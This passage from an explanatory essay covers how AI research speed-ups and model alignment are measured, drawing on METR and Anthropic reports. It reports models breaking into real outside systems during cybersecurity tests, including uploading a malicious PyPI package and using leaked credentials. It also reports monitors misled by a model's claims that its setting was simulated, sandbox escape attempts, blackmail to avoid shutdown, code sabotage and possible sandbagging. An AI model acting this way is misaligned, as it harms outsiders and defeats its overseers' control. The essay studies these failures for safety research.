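The growth in Anthropic's code output is ambiguous too. Kwa argues that an eightfold rise would be impossible if code were useful only in fixed proportion to other research work. But the rise could mean that coding has become at least 23 times faster, and that other work now takes most of researchers' time and limits their progress. It could also mean that coding has sped up much less, but extra code is very valuable, so researchers write a lot more of it.

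*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) also reports a pilot experiment that avoids asking people to work without AI. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two models on one task with an easily measured result, so it does not show how much either would speed up a whole research programme. METR could repeat it with each new model and multiply the speed-ups, but this would also compound the errors.

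### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is the quality of a company's software and E is its cumulative research effort, then A is proportional to E^r.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month is proportional to A. Each doubling of cumulative effort requires twice as much new work as the last one, but the company now has 2^r times as many researchers to do it. The doubling therefore takes

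2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Software gain per doubling of effort | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 22.4 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | 4.2 months |

If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down. If r is 1.5, any number of doublings would fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would prevent this in practice, but progress could become extremely fast before the company reached it.

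Progress needs a higher r to accelerate if computing power also limits research. If effort rises only with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation, r has to exceed 2. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore splits the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Each stage's strength is the percentage gain it produces from a 1% gain in the stage before, and the loop accelerates when the product of the three strengths exceeds 1. Strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.6 multiply to 1.2, but lowering the middle one to 0.4 reduces the product to 0.96.

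Davidson thinks METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than expected and the last stage slightly stronger. For the middle stage, the findings rule out the view that extra labour is useless without faster growth in computing power, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Davidson gives no single value for the whole loop and concludes that it "could go either way".

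Others think acceleration is more likely. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, and Cotra calculates that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback loop does not accelerate. Current estimates therefore range from a large but limited speed-up to an explosive one.

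### Who could narrow the estimate

Companies could estimate r from their own records. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every nine months and its research staff doubles every 12. If effort means staff alone, r is 12/9, or 1.3. But if computing power for experiments has grown faster than staff, and the two together double every eight months, r is 8/9, or 0.9. The first figure is higher because it leaves out the extra computing power, which produced some of the gains. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without the company's data on staff, AI use and experiments.

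An experiment could separate the effects of the two inputs. A company could give similar research teams the same AI models but randomly assign them different amounts of computing power, then give teams the same computing power but randomly assign them different models, and compare how much each team improves the software. Records of which ideas worked in small experiments but failed in large training runs would also help. Davidson notes that METR's findings don't settle whether much progress depends on methods that only work at large scale, although the lack of visible bottlenecks is evidence that it doesn't. If progress does depend on such methods, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might progress much more slowly.

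Only companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can run such experiments on their own research or release the records. Anthropic showed METR a good deal, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Anthropic could use the same arrangement to let METR publish a range for r without the figures behind it.

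METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, so publishing it would not have resolved the uncertainty. Complete records could establish r for the discoveries a company has already made, but r for future discoveries depends on how hard they turn out to be, which the company's own researchers can only forecast.

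## Measuring whether a model is aligned

Tests show less about whether a model is aligned than about what it can do. A model that finishes a week-long programming task can do the work, but a model that behaves well in a test may have done so for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), there is no settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

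Alignment is hard to measure partly because the term covers several properties. Researchers may want to know how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, whether it would do something terrible once in a billion requests, whether it has learned a goal nobody intended, or whether it acts differently when it detects signs of a test.

### How often a model misbehaves in ordinary use

The simplest of these is the share of ordinary tasks in which a model does some specified bad thing, such as deleting files that it should have left alone. Companies estimate it by having people or other AI models review records of its work. If reviewers check N randomly chosen tasks, find no case, and would notice a share s of the real ones, the rule of three puts the true rate below about

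3/(s × N)

Three million clean tasks put the rate below one in a million if the reviewers notice every case. If they notice only one case in a hundred, the limit is one in 10,000.

A company can easily review more tasks, but it rarely knows how likely a review is to catch misbehavior. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It replayed three of them to an AI monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have caught two and probably missed the worst one, in which the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor accepted this claim and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about 50% when researchers hid the model's written reasoning from it.

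Three incidents are too few to estimate s. Even if they were a random sample, catching two of the three would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers gives another estimate of the total number of cases. Suppose Ana finds 40 cases and Ben finds 50, with 20 in common. Ben found half of Ana's cases, so his 50 are probably about half of the total. That makes about 100 cases, of which both reviewers missed about 30. But if Ana and Ben believe the same excuses, they will miss the same cases, and the estimate will be too low.

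Reviewers can also miss cases by leaving relevant transcripts out of their search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

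The four incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 70 million of the transcripts scanned. That figure means very little, because few of the transcripts gave a model a chance to attack anyone. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%.

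How often a model misbehaves in ordinary use depends on how often tempting situations arise and how often the model misbehaves in them. Testers can measure how the model behaves by creating such situations, but only records of real use can show how often they arise. Anthropic says it does not know this for the situations behind its incidents. The overall rate of misbehavior can also rise without any change in the model, for example if users give it more tasks that have no legitimate solution.

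### Failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in a million requests would occur about a thousand times in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to forecast such failures from a few hundred or a few thousand test queries.

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved, so it treats a query with a one in 10,000 chance and a query with no chance at all as equally safe. The forecast uses the difference between them:

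1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by collecting many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful one.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such high scores are, and fit a straight line. Statistical theory suggests that the extremes of many distributions come close to such a line.
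4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in step 3 means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
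|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A developer who saw only the thousand test queries would probably have seen no failure, yet could expect trouble at a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining queries. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

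Over all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates here because they give a developer false confidence.

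There is less evidence on misaligned behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave a model many standing instructions, like those businesses write for their assistants, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no instruction in the small sample had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match what it does in open-ended work.

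The forecasts were tested for at most a thousand times as many queries as had been sampled. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that future queries will come from the same mix as the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model.

Applying the forecast to agents would also take a lot of time. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating one such situation 100 times would take 1,000 to 3,400 hours. Even then, researchers would be unlikely to see a failure that occurs in well under 1% of runs. The forecast would need 100 runs for each of hundreds of situations.

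### Goals that nobody intended

Training might also give a model a hidden objective that its developers did not intend. Researchers look for such objectives by auditing the model, which can include questioning it, searching its training data and examining its internal activity. To test how well audits work, they can deliberately train a model to have such an objective and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

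In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

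All four teams searched for the same goal in the same model, so this result does not establish a detection rate of 75%. Estimating a rate would require many models with different goals, and some with none so that researchers could also count false alarms.

Suppose researchers knew the rate. If the chance of a hidden goal was h before the audit, the audit finds a share d of such goals, and it finds nothing, the chance falls to

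h × (1 − d)/(1 − h × d)

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit that detects 75% of such goals finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.7%. It falls only to 7.7% if the audit detects 25% of them.

Auditors probably detect planted goals more often than they would detect goals that arise by accident. Researchers plant goals they can describe, and the auditors know there is likely to be something to find. An accidental goal might be vaguer, or affect the model's behaviour only in unusual situations.

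A test that detects a fault researchers trained into a model can still miss one that arose without their intending it. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. To check that the test could detect a fault, it included a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. All eight ordinary models scored 0%, including Claude Mythos 5, which had caused the most worrying of the real incidents.

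### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, affects all of these measurements. Researchers estimate it by reading the model's written reasoning, interrupting the model with questions, and changing the evidence it sees. They can also use interpretability tools, which are meant to identify what the model's internal activity represents. These methods produced very different results for Claude Mythos 5.

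The evaluation instructed the model to hack a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model mostly called all of this a simulation.

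Anthropic counted three points in the reasoning, about 1% of all actions, at which the model clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet. But when researchers showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them real. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during its task.

The model's answers depended on how researchers asked. It admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of cases when they asked normally, and in 27% when they described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it gave some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to claiming certainty that nothing was real, and in only 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

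In July, Anthropic reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims. Two interpretability tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, but one can produce made-up explanations and the other produces only single-word scores. Anthropic still trusts these tools less than models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting the tools' output.

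In Anthropic's simulations, testing seems to make models look less safe than they are, the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The company ran 150 hacking exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. In all of those harmful runs, it had described its surroundings as fake or the people it met as bots or actors.

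Let a be the share of runs in which a model takes its surroundings for a test. If it misbehaves at a rate m₁ in those runs and m₀ in the others, its overall rate is

a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

With invented figures, and a model that suspects a test in 60% of tests but in only 5% of ordinary tasks, the two kinds of bias look like this:

| The model's habit | m₁ | m₀ | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use |
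|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves better when it suspects a test | 0% | 5% | 2% | 4.75% |
| Behaves worse when it suspects a test | 40% | 0% | 24% | 2% |

Developers would badly misjudge both models if they assumed that the test rate applied everywhere. The second model would also be far more dangerous than it appears in the table if it often mistook the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic suggests that models may learn to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in simulations.

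Sorting runs by what the model says about its surroundings can't show that its beliefs about them caused the behaviour, since the model may be making excuses for something it would do anyway. Changing the evidence the model sees is a better test. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of replies mentioning that the system might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

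In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the share of replies that engaged with the system from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission, and awareness of a test explains little of it.

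### Why the tests gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises, so it can now measure this known failure.

Results from its new tests show how little one of them reveals about another:

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to escape from a sandbox |
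|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, but Sonnet 4.6 tried more often to escape its sandbox, the restricted computing environment it was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, but it did severe harm in a third of its hacking exercises. With 150 runs per model, chance alone could shift the one-third figure by about seven or eight percentage points either way. The meaning of the figure is more uncertain, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour and may build an unconvincing simulation.

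The length of a test also matters. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. A short test would have made it look much more obedient than it was in a session of nearly 1,900 actions.

Anthropic's tests also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 was better aligned. Only one version was trained on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The other scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no bigger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the version without these tasks much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

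Adding more test questions would not have solved this problem. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, however many questions each model answers. Reducing that variation requires training more copies, which is very expensive for a company's largest models. A test aimed at the right fault can help more. In a later experiment, Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. A version trained with a broader set of practice tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

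Companies could also estimate the chance that the next incident will be a kind of failure they have not yet seen. A standard statistical method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 20 incidents included eight kinds seen only once, the chance would be about 8/20, or 40%. This assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, which a new model could easily change.

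### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). To defend the rating, the company argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment that appears across all kinds of situations. It also expects little harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Tests support this last claim least, because testers would have to create the right situation by luck.

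In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the effects of training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

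The value of a reassuring result depends on how often the methods would produce it if the risk were high. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods correctly report a low risk 90% of the time when it is low. If they also report a low risk 60% of the time when it is high, a reassuring report lowers that estimate only to 14%. If they make that mistake 5% of the time, it lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Researchers can't calculate the mistake rate without examples of models known to be dangerous, and models with deliberately planted faults are an imperfect substitute.

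Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it removed nothing from it. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version could tell.

The claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is easier to check than the claim that it has good intentions, but it has to be checked again for every model. Models improve so quickly that one model's inability to cause a catastrophe is little evidence about its successor a year later. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. A misaligned model could also deliberately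 do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so even checking that a model is too weak depends partly on its alignment.

### Situations that nobody can rehearse

The hardest thing to measure is what a model would do with a real chance to escape human control or seize power. Researchers cannot give a model that chance, because a bad result would be the disaster they want to prevent.

Researchers can simulate high-stakes situations to see how models behave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. In earlier simulations, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These results are useful warnings, but a model that behaves well in such a test may have noticed that the situation was simulated. Making the simulation more convincing helps only up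 to a point. Anthropic expects that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated for its tests to simulate realistically.

Better interpretability might let researchers learn how a model would act in an emergency without staging one. The weights of a finished model are fixed, and together with an input they determine the probability of every possible response, so there is already a definite answer to what the model would do in a fully specified emergency. Researchers could learn that answer if they could read what the model was trying to achieve from its weights and internal activity.

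But astronomers could check their spectroscopes against known elements in a laboratory. Interpretability researchers can check their tools against goals they have planted in models, but nobody knows how closely these resemble goals that arise naturally. Current tools are also far from sufficient. Anthropic had the complete record of what Mythos 5 did, full access to the model and time to investigate, and its researchers still disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

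The argument that no test can settle whether a model is aligned rests on the input the model might receive rather than on the model itself. A real opportunity to seize power might come after months of work, involve messages from other AI systems and depend on technology that does not exist yet. Nobody can specify all of that today, and small differences can matter, as the three turns after the reminder did for Mythos 5. Even perfect knowledge of the model's current goals might not show what it would do after such a history.

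This argument rules out a guarantee that a model is aligned, but tests and interpretability can still provide evidence. If a model tries to seize power in a convincing simulation, researchers have found a serious problem, though a model that passes the test may still be unsafe. Researchers might also find that a model has goals general enough to guide it in most situations, including ones nobody has described.

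Researchers could measure how far to trust interpretability findings by testing predictions. One team would use interpretability tools to forecast how a model will behave in harmless situations unlike any used to build the tools, and another team would then run the model. A hundred correct forecasts in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for situations of that kind is below about 3%. Whether that rate applies to a real chance to take control would still be a matter of judgment, because the model may detect that the stakes are different.
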